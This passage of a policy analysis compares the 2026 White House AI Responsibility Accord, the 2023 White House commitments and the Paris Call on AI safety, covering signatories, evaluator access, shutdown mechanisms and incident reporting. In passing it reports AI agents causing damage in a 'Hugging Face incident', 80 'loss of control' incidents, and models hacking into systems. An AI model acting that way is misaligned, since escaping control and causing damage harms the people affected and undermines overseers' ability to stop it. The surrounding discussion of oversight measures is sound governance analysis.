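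The Accord has a narrower range than the White House commitments of July 2023. Its four layers contain nothing on public reports, the security of model weights, labelling AI-generated material or research on social harms. A company could carry out all four and tell the public nothing about the results. Within its range, though, it asks for more than the 2023 text did:

- It covers models during training, while the 2023 companies promised red-teaming only for major public releases.
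- It gives responsibility to a named team and to the board, where the 2023 text assigned it to nobody.
- It calls for an outsider to check the company's safeguards as well as its models.

The two texts also differ on future law. The 2023 promises were to last only until regulations replaced them. In the Accord, the companies commit to the controls "regardless of whether this is required", and the text says only that it "may make sense" to write them into law later. President Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move away from the president's June order on government review of models.

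In September the president posed very little of the regulatory threat that drives Segerson and Miceli's model, which may help explain why the terms on outside access were so loose. But the companies had other reasons to sign, including the summer's incidents and the prospect of action by states and courts. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

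The 2023 commitments don't seem to have been the Accord's main template. Both texts mention cyber, biological and chemical dangers and provide for companies to share best practices, but so do many others. The clause on models that hack into systems very likely came from the incidents of 2026. Four of the seven original signatories of the 2023 commitments signed the Accord, along with Nvidia, which had joined the commitments in September 2023, and xAI, which had never joined them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

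The origin of the clause on outside evaluators is less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the six companies, had promised embedded evaluators less than three weeks before, and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" fits both their plans and the accounting model. The other four had not made that promise, so the text may have had to require less for all six to sign it.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris at which governments and companies signed a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the French presidency's account. The declaration's origins are unusually easy to trace because it names the texts it builds on, including the G7's Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments. It also cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", without explaining who issued it or what it asks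 for.

Published lists of signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), published that evening, lists six governments and the same nine companies plus Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable because it comes from a government that signed.

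Several terms carry over from Seoul. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to work on a governance structure with defined responsibilities and adequate resources. They also agree to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but qualify this twice, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". OpenAI and Anthropic could meet this commitment with the arrangements they already had.

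In the most concrete new term, developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model they control, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents that the public had never used did the damage.

However, the declaration doesn't specify when a developer has to use the mechanism. A company could install one, discover that its model was extremely dangerous, leave the model running and still have kept this promise. The term would work much better combined with the one from Seoul, where developers promised to halt but had no duty to build the means of stopping a model.

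The declaration also adds several terms on sharing information:

- Signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- They commit to reporting and early warning systems for serious incidents, and recognize the value of classifying incidents in the same way.
- Governments will offer confidential channels for employees who want to raise concerns.

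A standard format could be quite useful, because readers currently have to compare company reports that measure different things. The alert system is less developed. The signatories call rapid alerts essential, but they only recognize the value of "exploring" whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Unlike the Accord after 3 December, the declaration sets no dates.

Stanciuc reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the Call is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The Seoul commitments had no shared limits either, but they asked companies to set their own, which the Paris text does not. Signatories do commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. That could be demanding in Europe, but it adds little for a developer in a country with few such standards.

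Anthropic had by then withdrawn its general promise to stop, so a new promise of that kind would have been much harder to get. That may be why the drafters chose a shutdown mechanism, which is cheap to build and doesn't put a company at a disadvantage until the company uses it.

Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although both had accepted the stricter promise in Seoul and had signed the Accord at the White House six weeks earlier. The United States didn't sign either, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google's and Meta's choices are consistent with companies signing only when their own government asks, but Microsoft's are not, because it signed in Paris and not in Washington. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both.
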